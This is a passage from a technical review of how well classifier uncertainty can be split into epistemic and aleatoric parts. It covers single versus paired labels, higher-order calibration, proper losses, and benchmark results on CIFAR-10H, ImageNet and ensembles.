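Binning causes a further problem when disagreements between members cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin contains two equally common kinds of case. One member gives the first kind 0.6 and the second 0.8, and the other member does the reverse. On each case the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.01. But both members average 0.7 over the bin, so their disagreement counts in the variance and not in the squared distance. If 70% of each kind are positive, the classifier is epistemically calibrated but has an EECE of 0.01. If 80% of each kind are positive, the mean is wrong by 0.1 but the EECE is zero.

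This probably explains an odd result on handwritten digits. For illustration only, Hoarau included three methods without real ensemble members and drew artificial members at random around each prediction. One of these methods was at least 99% accurate and had an ordinary calibration error of about 0.01, but its EECE was 0.14. A mean wrong enough to produce that EECE could hardly have been so accurate. More likely, the artificial disagreement averaged out within the bins. With coarse bins, the EECE can therefore change with the size of the spread without showing whether that size is right.

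With exact groups, an ensemble can pass Hoarau's criterion even when its spread is badly wrong. In World 1, every scan has a true chance of 0.8, so the spread should be zero. An ensemble in which 80% of the members give every scan a probability of 1 and the rest give 0 has a variance of 0.16, the largest possible with that mean, yet its error under the criterion is zero. In World 2, where the image determines every label, an ensemble whose members all give 0.8 wrongly shows no epistemic uncertainty, and its error is also zero. To catch either mistake, a tester would have to compare the spread with how much the true probabilities vary among the scans in a group, which is hard because each scan normally has only one label.

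## Whether labels can tell ignorance from chance

With one label per scan, a tester cannot check whether a spread has the right size without assuming something about how the scans are related. A second label for each scan can make this assumption unnecessary, but one is never available for many of the outcomes that hospitals care about.

### One label per scan

Suppose a tester samples scans at random from a large population, and the classifier outputs 0.8 for every scan. In World 1, each scan has a true chance of 0.8 of being labelled positive. In World 2, 80% of the scans are certain to be positive and the rest are certain to be negative, so a randomly chosen scan also has a positive label with probability 0.8. In both worlds, the labels in the tester's records are independent of each other and every output is 0.8. Any given set of records therefore has the same probability in both worlds,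 so any test based on the records gives each verdict equally often in both. This applies to calibration error, AUROC and any measure invented later.

Looking at the images doesn't help by itself. If someone tossed World 1's coin in advance for every possible image and fixed the labels accordingly, the result would be a version of World 2, because the image would then determine the label. If no image appears twice, the tester sees each toss only once and can't know whether it happened before or after the scan. A test that correctly reports "chance" for 95% of datasets from World 1 would therefore also report "chance", wrongly, for 95% of datasets from these versions of World 2, averaged over all the ways the advance tosses could fall.

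*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about predicting from an X-ray whether a patient needs a plaster cast. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result by Rina Foygel Barber that, without assumptions about the true class probabilities, ordinary labelled data can't show how close a model's predictions are to them.

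Single labels do determine the total uncertainty from ignorance and chance. If a group's mean prediction $m$ is calibrated, the variance of the true probabilities within the group is between 0 and $m(1-m)$. When $m = 0.8$, the upper limit is 0.16, which is the variance in World 2. When $m = 0.99$, the limit is 0.0099, so telling ignorance from chance matters much less for predictions that are both confident and calibrated.

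### Assumptions that break the tie

One useful assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar images have similar true probabilities. Suppose 100 scans differ only in slight pixel noise and 80 are positive. If the true chance of a positive label barely varies among them, it must be about 0.8 for each, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that machine learning depends on such assumptions because it usually sees at most one label for any exact input. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods make the assumption explicit by treating all inputs in a region as having the same label probabilities. The assumption can fail, for example when a hairline fracture changes very few pixels but settles the diagnosis.

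A developer can also assume that the true probabilities belong to a particular class of models. If the probability of disease depends only on the size of a tumour, differing labels among tumours of the same size must be due to chance. If the class is correct, there is enough data and the computation is feasible, a Bayesian posterior concentrates on the true function. However, Ahdritz and colleagues note that developers can rarely check whether their class is correct.

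Johnson and colleagues built a problem with a single input, in which the true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. After training on a large sample, an ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier both gave low uncertainty estimates in a region where they had failed to fit the pattern.

The third way to break the tie is a prior. A prior over functions can link cases to one another, for example by favouring smooth functions, and the labels can then change the developer's mind. A prior that only divides its weight between World 1 and the advance-toss versions of World 2 has no such link. By Bayes' rule,

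$$\frac{P(\text{World 1} \mid D)}{P(\text{World 2} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{World 1})}{P(\text{World 2})} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(D \mid \text{World 1})}{P(D \mid \text{World 2})}}_{=\,1}$$

If one developer starts at 50:50 and another at 90:10, both will still hold their starting odds after a million scans, so the labels can't settle their disagreement. Either may have good reasons for those odds, such as knowing how much detail a scanner loses. But then that knowledge, not the labels, supports the reported split between chance and ignorance.

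### Losses on single labels

Some developers try to avoid a prior over weights by training a network to output a second-order prediction directly. They need a loss that compares this prediction with each label, and they often use an ordinary loss averaged over the first-order predictions. Bengs and colleagues showed in 2022 that this averaged loss rewards false certainty.

With squared error, the reason is that the average loss of several predictions equals the loss of their mean plus their variance, the same identity that undermined Hoarau's error measure. Suppose a network finds 0.7 and 0.9 equally plausible as the probability of a positive label for a scan. If it outputs both, its average loss is 0.05 for a positive label and 0.65 for a negative one. If it outputs 0.8 with full certainty about that probability, its loss is 0.04 or 0.64. For either label, the loss is lower by 0.01, which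 is the variance. The theorem covers every loss under which replacing a set of predictions with their average never increases the loss, including the logarithmic loss. A network that minimises such a loss reports a coin's bias with full certainty after ten tosses, just as it does after ten thousand.

The usual remedy adds a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues proved that if $\lambda$ is too small, the false certainty remains, and if it is too large, the prediction does not converge to the truth. They also simulated a fair coin and one that lands heads 5% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, the loss-minimising prediction was certain after ten tosses. Larger penalties left some spread, which narrowed with more tosses, but after 100,000 tosses of the fair coin it was about ten times as wide with $\lambda = 10$ as with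 $\lambda = 0.1$. By then the spread was also practically the same for both coins, whereas a posterior from a uniform prior would be less than half as wide for the biased one.

A better-designed loss might seem to be the answer, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that none exists. A strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report the single best one, and for ordinary probabilities squared error does this. The argument that no loss does it for second-order predictions takes only a few lines. Let $R$ be the second-order prediction that a forecaster reports and $L(R, y)$ its loss when the label is $y$. If the forecaster's actual belief about the true probability has mean $b$, the expected loss is

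$$b\,L(R,1) + (1-b)\,L(R,0)$$

A forecaster's expected loss depends on their belief only through its mean, $b$. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a scan has a true chance of 0.8 of being positive, and another thinks the scan is a certain positive with probability 0.8 and a certain negative otherwise. Both have $b = 0.8$, so every report has the same expected loss for both of them. The loss therefore can't make an honest report the only best report for each forecaster, because their beliefs are different distributions.

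Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem for classification, that under certain conditions no loss can be proper even in the weaker sense, which only requires an honest report to tie for best. This appears to be too strong, because the squared error of the mean prediction meets one set of their conditions, and an honest report ties for best under it. But every other report with the same mean also ties, so this loss does not reward a network for getting the spread right.

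The result doesn't count against a posterior derived from a prior, because the posterior's spread isn't chosen to improve a score on single labels. Take a uniform prior on a coin's bias. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.12 after 8 heads in 10 tosses and 0.004 after 8,000 in 10,000. It narrows because the prior and likelihood explicitly assume that all the tosses come from one coin. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level seems to require a prior, which then influences the method's uncertainty estimate.

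Someone who wants epistemic uncertainty without a prior can't get it by minimising a loss on single labels. A Bayesian can derive a spread, but scoring it against those same labels one at a time won't confirm its size. However, the proof covers only losses that score one label at a time. If two labels share the same true probability and the loss scores them together, the expected loss also depends on the average of the squared probability, and therefore on the variance.

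### A second label

Suppose each label is one radiologist's opinion of a scan. The true class probability for a scan is the share of radiologists who would say it shows disease. In World 1, for each scan, 80% of radiologists would say it shows disease. In World 2, radiologists all agree about each scan, and they judge that 80% of scans show disease. The tester asks two randomly chosen radiologists to read each scan independently.

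| Two opinions on one scan | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "disease" | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0 |
| Both "no disease" | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Agreement | 68% | 100% |

A single disagreement rules out World 2. Ten agreements in a row would occur only about 2% of the time in World 1.

The pairs also give the size of the correct spread. If $Q$ is the true probability for a scan, the share of scans with two positive labels is the average of $Q^2$, so the variance within the group is

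$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = P(\text{both positive}) - P(\text{positive})^2$$

This variance is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 in World 1 and 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 in World 2. Half the disagreement rate, 0.16 in World 1 and 0 in World 2, is the irreducible part of the squared error. With single labels, Perez-Lebel and colleagues could only put a lower bound on the variance. Pairs of labels measure it even if the classifier has discarded the relevant detail. But pairs don't show which scans in World 2 are the certain positives, so a hospital would learn that a better classifier is possible but wouldn't yet have one.

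### Training on pairs

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their analogy is a student who copies in an exam: someone who already knows the answer gains nothing by looking at another person's. They train a network to predict the two labels of an image jointly. In use, the network needs no second label. It first gives the probability of a label, say $p(1)$ for disease, and then the probability $p(1 \mid 1)$ that a second annotator would choose disease if the first had done so. The estimated variance is

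$$V = p(1)\,\big[p(1 \mid 1) - p(1)\big]$$

In World 1 the first opinion gives no information about the second, so a well-trained network has $V$ = 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0. In World 2 the first opinion determines the second, so $V$ = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when its estimates match the mean and variance of the true probabilities within each group of inputs that it treats alike. Developers can therefore use the familiar methods for ordinary calibration, with pairs of labels instead of single labels. The variance also limits how often the true probability can be far from the prediction. If a network calibrated on pairs reports a variance of 0.0005, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of such cases, though any particular scan may be among the rest.

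A real network won't be perfectly calibrated on pairs. For two classes, Johnson and colleagues give a correction that uses a separate set of paired labels to widen the intervals as needed. The guarantee then holds with high probability, whatever the true probabilities are and however poor the network is. They illustrated it with a million pairs, far more than most hospitals could collect.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from at least 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. They treated the share of annotators who chose each class as its true probability. They also tested a harder version with added classes and scrambled central pixels. The table compares the variance each method reported with the actual squared error of its probabilities, both summed over the classes.

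| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| The same with a Gaussian-process-like output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

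The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its spread and ordinary calibration error didn't change. The networks trained on pairs gave higher uncertainty estimates when their predictions were further from the truth. All the methods received two labels per image in this final stage of training, but the others treated the labels as separate examples, so the advantage probably came from the pairing. With a dataset this small, the paired networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with an extra penalty.

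### More than two labels

Two labels per scan reveal the variance of the true probabilities, but different distributions can have the same variance. Suppose half the scans in one group have a true probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9. In another group, 32% have a probability of 0, 36% have 0.5 and 32% have 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both. Yet the average entropy, the aleatoric part of the formula, is 0.47 bits in the first group and 0.36 in the second. Because both distributions are symmetric, three labels per scan don't distinguish them either. Four labels can, because all four agree on about 66% of scans in the first group and 69% in the second.

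Ahdritz and colleagues define the property that would settle such cases. A classifier is *higher-order calibrated* if, among the cases that receive a given second-order prediction, the true probabilities are distributed exactly as that prediction states. In the notation used for Hoarau's criterion, which constrains only the mean of each such group,

$$Q \mid \Pi(X) = \Psi \;\sim\; \Psi \quad \text{for every } \Psi$$

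The ensembles that passed Hoarau's criterion with the wrong spread in World 1 and World 2 fail this one.

If a classifier meets this condition, the aleatoric part of the entropy formula equals the average true entropy of the cases with that prediction, and the epistemic part equals the average divergence of their true probabilities from the group's mean. Both equalities hold without any assumption about how images relate to labels. Ahdritz and colleagues also prove a converse, that a classifier must be higher-order calibrated if it gets the average aleatoric uncertainty right under every concave measure of entropy. These results concern averages over groups. A classifier that can't distinguish two scans can't give each its own aleatoric uncertainty.

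A tester with $k$ labels per case can verify a weaker version that compares predicted and observed sets of $k$ labels. Ordinary calibration is the version with $k = 1$, and the condition approaches higher-order calibration as $k$ grows, with a gap of at most $1/\sqrt{k}$ for two classes. This gap is twice the average difference in the probability of disease, so with 100 labels per scan that difference is at most 0.05. For two classes, $k$ labels determine the first $k$ moments of the true probabilities, which are the averages of $Q, Q^2, \ldots, Q^k$. Two labels per case are enough if the developer measures uncertainty by $4p(1-p)$ instead of by entropy.

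Their formula requires about 74,000 double-labelled cases in each group to guarantee an estimate of that quantity within 0.1 at 95% confidence. This bound is cautious, and simply counting disagreements would require far fewer cases. In World 1, 1,000 pairs already give a standard error of about 0.03.

One of their methods takes an ordinary classifier, groups cases by its predictions, and collects $k$ labels for each case in a calibration set. The new second-order prediction for a group is the list of its cases' label frequencies. With few labels per case, these frequencies vary more than the true probabilities do. In World 1, two labels per scan would give frequencies of 1 for 64% of scans, 0.5 for 32% and 0 for 4%, a variance of 0.08, although the true variance is zero. This false variance is $0.16/k$, so it falls to about 0.003 with 50 labels per scan.

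Ahdritz and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10H, calibrating on half the images and testing on the other half. The table gives the average error in the estimated aleatoric uncertainty.

| Labels per calibration image | Error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.026 |

An ensemble of eight networks trained without repeated labels had an error of 0.308, about the same as the method with two labels per example. The ensemble was also slightly more accurate, at 93% against 91%. On about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labelled for emotion by ten people, the method's error fell from 0.35 with two labels to 0.04 with ten. The best figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the "true" probabilities were frequencies among the same limited number of annotators.

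The images that the calibrated classifier marked as mostly epistemic were generally odd but recognisable, such as objects seen from strange angles. Those it marked as mostly aleatoric were mainly blurred or ambiguous. A few of these looked clear, including one of a cat in someone's arms, but the annotators had disagreed about how to label them.

### Outcomes that happen only once

A patient either relapses within five years or doesn't, and nobody can run the five years again. Asking two pathologists whether the relapse occurred produces two labels, but not two independent draws from the true class probabilities. If the records are good, the pathologists will always agree, so the calculation would give a variance of 0.16 in World 1 as well. The hospital would wrongly conclude that a better reading of the scan could have predicted every relapse.

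A second draw would require another patient with the same scan. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that health outcomes occur only once per patient, and regard this limitation as inherent to the task. The hospital could match patients whose scans look alike, but this brings back the smoothness assumption. If matched patients have the same outcome clearly more often than 68% of the time, the true probabilities must vary across the group. An agreement rate of 68% can't distinguish the two worlds, because World 1 produces it and so does World 2 if the matching misses the detail that decides the outcome.

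Without repeated labels, a tester can still refute some second-order predictions. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* calls a set of classifiers calibrated if some weighted average of its members is calibrated, and one label per input is enough to test this. Suppose one network gives every scan a 0.6 probability of relapse, another gives every scan 0.7, and 80% of the patients relapse. No weighted average of the two reaches 0.8, so a large enough test will reject the set. If the networks instead give 0.7 and 0.9, their equally weighted average is 0.8, so the set passes.

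Passing the test doesn't show that a set's spread is right. A set containing only the prediction 0.8 passes in both worlds, and so does a set whose members predict 0 and 1. Adding members can't make a passing set fail, so the test can reject a set for being too narrow to include a calibrated average, but never for being too wide.

### Annotators who share a bias

Even where second opinions are easy to get, they may not measure what a hospital needs to know. In their worked example, Ahdritz and colleagues define the true probability of needing a cast as a probability over all doctors' opinions. If every doctor mistakes a harmless scar for a tumour, they will all agree on each scan with a scar, however many are asked. A classifier trained on these labels could be higher-order calibrated and correctly predict what doctors would say, yet report no uncertainty of either kind about a diagnosis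 that is always wrong. The hospital needs a different label, such as a biopsy result, which is again an outcome that each patient has only once.

A bias that only some annotators share causes a different error. Suppose radiologists at half the clinics would call every scan in a group diseased, and radiologists at the other clinics would do so 60% of the time. The overall rate is 80% for each scan, as in World 1, so the correct variance is zero. If both opinions on a scan come from the same clinic, the share with two positives is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, and the estimated variance is 0.04. The tester would mistake a difference between clinics for a difference between scans. Choosing the two radiologists independently from all the clinics lowers the share to 0.64 and removes the error.

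### Causes missing from the input

In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues used a simulated game in which a player can reach a goal sooner by crossing a frozen lake, but one patch of ice is unsafe and its position changes from game to game. The network was trained on pairs of routes taken by experts who always knew where the patch was, but its own input showed the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the network predicted a much higher probability for a route across the lake if the other expert had also taken it. This increase indicated that the network lacked information the experts had. A rule that rejected such routes left only the safe ones around the lake.

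This worked because the two experts in each pair faced the same patch. If the patch had moved between the two demonstrations, one expert's route would have added no information about the other's beyond the network's input, and the danger would have been indistinguishable from chance.

Suppose a blood test determines whether a patient has a disease, but a scan gives no information about the test result. Whatever the scan looks like, 80% of patients with that scan are ill.

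| What the two patients in a pair share | Agreement | Variance of the true probabilities | Uncertainty about a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same image | 68% | 0 | All aleatoric |
| The same image and blood result | 100% | 0.16 | All epistemic |

Both rows have the same patients and classifier, and differ only in which features count as the input in "the true class probabilities given the input". Bengs and colleagues (2022) list a lack of informative features among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty, while Johnson and colleagues treat the hidden patch as something the network doesn't know. These descriptions are compatible because Bengs and colleagues take the input to be what the classifier receives, while Johnson and colleagues also include what the experts could see.

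Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's point that the model determines whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance therefore applies to classifiers even when the tester has unlimited repeated labels. Those labels can show how much of the uncertainty is due to chance given a stated set of features, but not which features someone should have measured. If the labels of patients with the same image agree only 68% of the time, the hospital would gain nothing from a better image classifier, but a blood test could still remove every error.

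## How well current estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Once a hospital has fixed which features count as the input, a classifier's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have definite true values. Researchers have to agree on what an estimate should measure before they can judge whether it comes close to those values. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that researchers disagree even about which second-order predictions express the most epistemic uncertainty.

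### Conflicting definitions

Suppose a trained classifier has narrowed the probability of disease for one scan to two equally plausible values, 0 and 1. Kirchhof and colleagues describe three schools of thought about this case.

- If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among plausible models, it is as high as it can be. The entropy formula gives 1 bit.
- If it depends on how many models are still plausible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. The maximum would be a uniform distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1.
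- If it depends on how far the scan is from the training data, the second-order prediction alone doesn't determine it.

The first two schools rank the same predictions in opposite orders. The entropy formula gives the uniform distribution only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty because it measures how much we would learn from one label. One label would leave a wide range of plausible probabilities if we started from the uniform distribution, but it would settle the matter completely if we already knew the probability was either 0 or 1. Both schools measure something sensible, but their two measures can't both be the amount of epistemic uncertainty.

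Researchers have a similar disagreement about aleatoric uncertainty. If a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error will remain however much data there is. One school calls this error aleatoric because nothing within the chosen class of models can remove it, while another calls it epistemic because a more flexible model could. A developer who follows the first school may give up on reducing errors that a better network would avoid.

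Defining both kinds of uncertainty by the true class probabilities resolves this second conflict, because error from using the wrong kind of model then counts as epistemic. Estimates can also then be compared with definite values.

### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) distinguishes five reasons why a prediction can differ from the true probability.

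| Source | Why the prediction may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Approximation error | No setting of the weights gives the true probabilities |
| Estimation bias | Some setting does, but training on limited data leads systematically away from it |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample of patients would have produced a different network |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another random starting point or order of training would have done so |
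| Distributional uncertainty | The true probabilities in use differ from those in the training data |

Estimation bias comes largely from *regularisation*, the techniques used to keep a network from fitting noise, such as stopping training early. These techniques reduce variance by making the network depend less on which examples happen to be in its training set, but they also pull it towards simpler functions than the true one.

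To see how the first four sources combine, imagine repeating the whole development process many times, with a new training set and a new starting point each time. Let $h$ be the resulting prediction for one scan, $\bar h$ its average over the repetitions, and $Q$ the true probability. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}(h-Y)^2 = \underbrace{Q(1-Q)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(Q-\bar h)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(h)}_{\text{variance}}$$

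Approximation error and estimation bias make up the second term. Data and procedural uncertainty make up the third, which splits further. Writing $D$ for the training set and $\gamma$ for the random choices made in training,

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(h \mid D)\big]}_{\text{procedural}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[h \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data}}$$

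An ensemble's members all train on the same data, so they differ only in $\gamma$. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain shadow on their scan are ill, but in the training set 12 out of 15 are. Every member may then learn a probability near 0.8, whatever its starting point, and the ensemble's spread will be tiny. Across samples of 15 such patients, the share who are ill has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the ensemble's spread includes none of this variation.

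Bias doesn't appear in the spread either, just as disagreement gives no warning of errors that a whole ensemble shares.

### How bias gets counted as noise

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate their argument mainly with regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. A common design has one output for the predicted value $\hat f$ and another for the noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$. The developer trains both by minimising

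$$\frac{(y-\hat f)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\log \hat\sigma^2}{2}$$

For a given $\hat f$, this loss is lowest on average when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared distance between the predictions and the observed values. That distance includes the network's own error. If $f$ is the true average and $\sigma^2$ the true noise variance, the result is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + (f-\hat f)^2$$

If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the network's prediction is off by 0.3, the network estimates a noise variance of 0.10. Nine tenths of this supposedly aleatoric uncertainty comes from bias, which a better model could remove.

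The bias-variance decomposition carries over to classification, and holds in a general form for any strictly proper scoring rule. The effect on the aleatoric estimate carries over only in part. A classifier has no separate noise output, so its probability $s$ also determines its estimate of the noise, $s(1-s)$. If it is calibrated, then among the cases with score $s$,

$$s(1-s) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(1-Q)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

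The first term is the true aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the grouping loss, which is never negative. A calibrated classifier can therefore only overstate the average noise, as in regression. A miscalibrated classifier can also understate it. If the true probability is 0.5 and the network gives 0.9, its noise estimate is 0.09 instead of the correct 0.25.

### A simulation with a known answer

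To measure what the usual methods miss, Jiménez and colleagues chose the true function and noise for a one-dimensional problem. On the left of the range the function oscillates rapidly with almost no noise, and on the right it is smooth but noisy. They drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each from different starting points. The variance across these 200 networks was their reference for data and procedural uncertainty combined. They compared it with the estimates from an ensemble of 10 networks trained on one dataset and from several other methods.

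On the left, the ensemble failed to learn the oscillations. Its aleatoric estimate was high there although the data had almost no noise, and its epistemic estimate was low although the predictions were wrong. Both estimates would mislead a developer trying to improve the model.

The next table gives the average epistemic variance for some of the methods. In the bootstrap ensemble, each member trains on its own random resample of the data. The last three methods approximate a Bayesian posterior. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to it, the Laplace method places a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from it.

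| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 points, the ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. The ensemble leaves out data uncertainty, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Jiménez and colleagues found that procedural uncertainty was larger almost everywhere. The ensemble's networks also seem to have trained for half as long as the reference networks, which would tend to lower their variance and raise their bias. The comparison at 500 points looks fairer, and there the ensemble's estimate was about a third of the reference variance.

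The reference itself leaves out bias. With 100 points, the ensemble's predictions had a systematic error of 0.147 on average, so the squared bias was at least 0.02, about three times the ensemble's reported variance.

A second test used New York taxi trips, with the logarithm of trip duration as the target. Jiménez and colleagues imitated repeated sampling by splitting 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate datasets and training five networks on each. The average reference variance was about 0.013, while the estimate from an ensemble trained on one small dataset was 0.008. The ensemble's estimate was too low for most test trips (about 80% according to the text, 70% according to a figure caption). It was much closer to the procedural part alone, as the theory predicts.

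Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be reduced, checking for bias separately on held-out data, and using several methods together. The first recommendation suits ensembles, whose estimates leave out bias and data uncertainty. But it is not safe for the Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods, whose estimates were far above the reference. A developer who took 4.211 as a lower bound would greatly overestimate how much uncertainty could be reduced. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to the methods' failure to learn the function from so little data.

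A Bayesian could also object to the reference, because a posterior is meant to describe what someone should believe given the dataset they have, not how predictions would vary over datasets they never saw. If the prior and likelihood express what that person believes, the posterior variance of the true probability equals the squared error they expect from the mean prediction, whatever the source of that error, including bias.

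This is a good reply for an exact posterior from a prior that someone holds. As in Dawid's theorem, though, the guarantee holds only in the opinion of whoever holds the prior. In the simulation, the networks were biased towards smooth functions but the true function oscillated, so a posterior with the same bias could be confidently wrong in the same place. The reply doesn't apply to ensembles and rough approximations, which developers mostly use.

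### How closely the two estimates move together

Few people can retrain a large network hundreds of times, so Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used a test that needs less computation. If the two parts of the entropy formula measure different things, ranking images by each part shouldn't give nearly the same order. They reimplemented 19 methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace method, produce second-order predictions.

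On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. Images that ranked high on one estimate therefore tended to rank high on the other.

A high correlation doesn't by itself prove that the estimates are wrong, because the two kinds of uncertainty may themselves be correlated. In ImageNet, ambiguous images come from regions with fewer training examples, so a good classifier should also have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues tried to measure this effect by correlating the models' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. This figure is only a rough guide to how much correlation is unavoidable, because it comes from a different decomposition and from imperfect estimates, but it is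 well below 0.78.

Part of the explanation is that networks give flatter class probabilities for unfamiliar images. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) points out that this raises the average entropy, so the aleatoric estimate also flags images unlike the training data. When every member gives the same class a probability close to 1, entropy and disagreement are both small, so both estimates are low.

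The benchmark also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. For epistemic uncertainty, the task was to tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from moderately corrupted ones. The best method was the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training data in the network's internal features. It was the only method trained to detect corruptions of exactly that severity, which gave it an advantage, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level. For aleatoric uncertainty, the task was to predict how much human annotators disagreed about each image. Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this disagreement, while the Mahalanobis score had practically none.

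Pairing that score with the uncertainty of an ordinary network gave two estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this approach promising. Low correlation alone is easy to achieve, since a random number would be uncorrelated with anything. The pair is interesting because each estimate also did reasonably well on its own task, although the epistemic one had been trained for its task.

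They acknowledge that they used only two datasets, both for classification, and networks that had finished training on plenty of data. Estimates might behave differently where epistemic uncertainty is larger.

### Limits from the number of members

Some of the entanglement between aleatoric and epistemic estimates comes from how they are calculated. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) proved in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two.

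With five networks and two classes, the aleatoric estimate is zero only if every network gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The less popular class then gets zero, one or two votes, so the epistemic estimate is 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Any value in between requires a nonzero aleatoric estimate.

This severely limits how much of the uncertainty can be epistemic when the mean prediction is confident. Suppose the mean probability of disease is 0.02, so the total uncertainty is 0.14 bits. The epistemic part is largest when four networks give 0 and the fifth gives 0.1. The fifth network's entropy is 0.47 bits, which averages to 0.09 bits over the five networks and leaves only 0.05 bits for the epistemic part. With more networks, the predictions could disagree more sharply and still have the same mean.

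| Members | Largest possible epistemic share, mean probability 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 50 | 100% |

With 50 members, one member can give a probability of 1 while the other 49 give 0. With $N$ members, every forbidden combination has an aleatoric estimate of at most $1/N$ bits. Christensen and colleagues proved where the boundary lies for two classes and conjecture that the same description holds for more than two.

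Even without this limit, small ensembles underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average, because their members vary less around their own average than around the average of all the networks that training could have produced. Christensen and colleagues reduced this error with a *jackknife*, which recalculates the estimate with each member left out in turn and uses the changes to correct for the ensemble's small size.

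Christensen and colleagues then trained networks with between 4 million and 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, leaving out three classes to serve as unfamiliar images. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Accuracy and detection of unfamiliar images both improved, and the aleatoric estimate often detected those images better than the epistemic one. Larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the region where aleatoric uncertainty must exceed epistemic uncertainty. The researchers say this is not the only cause of the decline in the epistemic share.

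The size of an epistemic uncertainty estimate is a poor guide to how well it ranks cases. A hospital also can't compare the epistemic share of a 5-member ensemble's uncertainty with that of a 50-member ensemble.

### Shrinking spread in larger networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that estimated epistemic uncertainty can fall as a network gets larger even when there is little training data, so a lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the larger network has learned more. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, varying network width and the number of training images. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and rise with more weights, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

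On the digits, the epistemic estimate fell with more data, but it also fell with more weights. On CIFAR-10, it dipped for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected a peak. In a separate test with ensembles of a larger type of network, the estimate *rose* with the number of images up to about a thousand. Below that number, it was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

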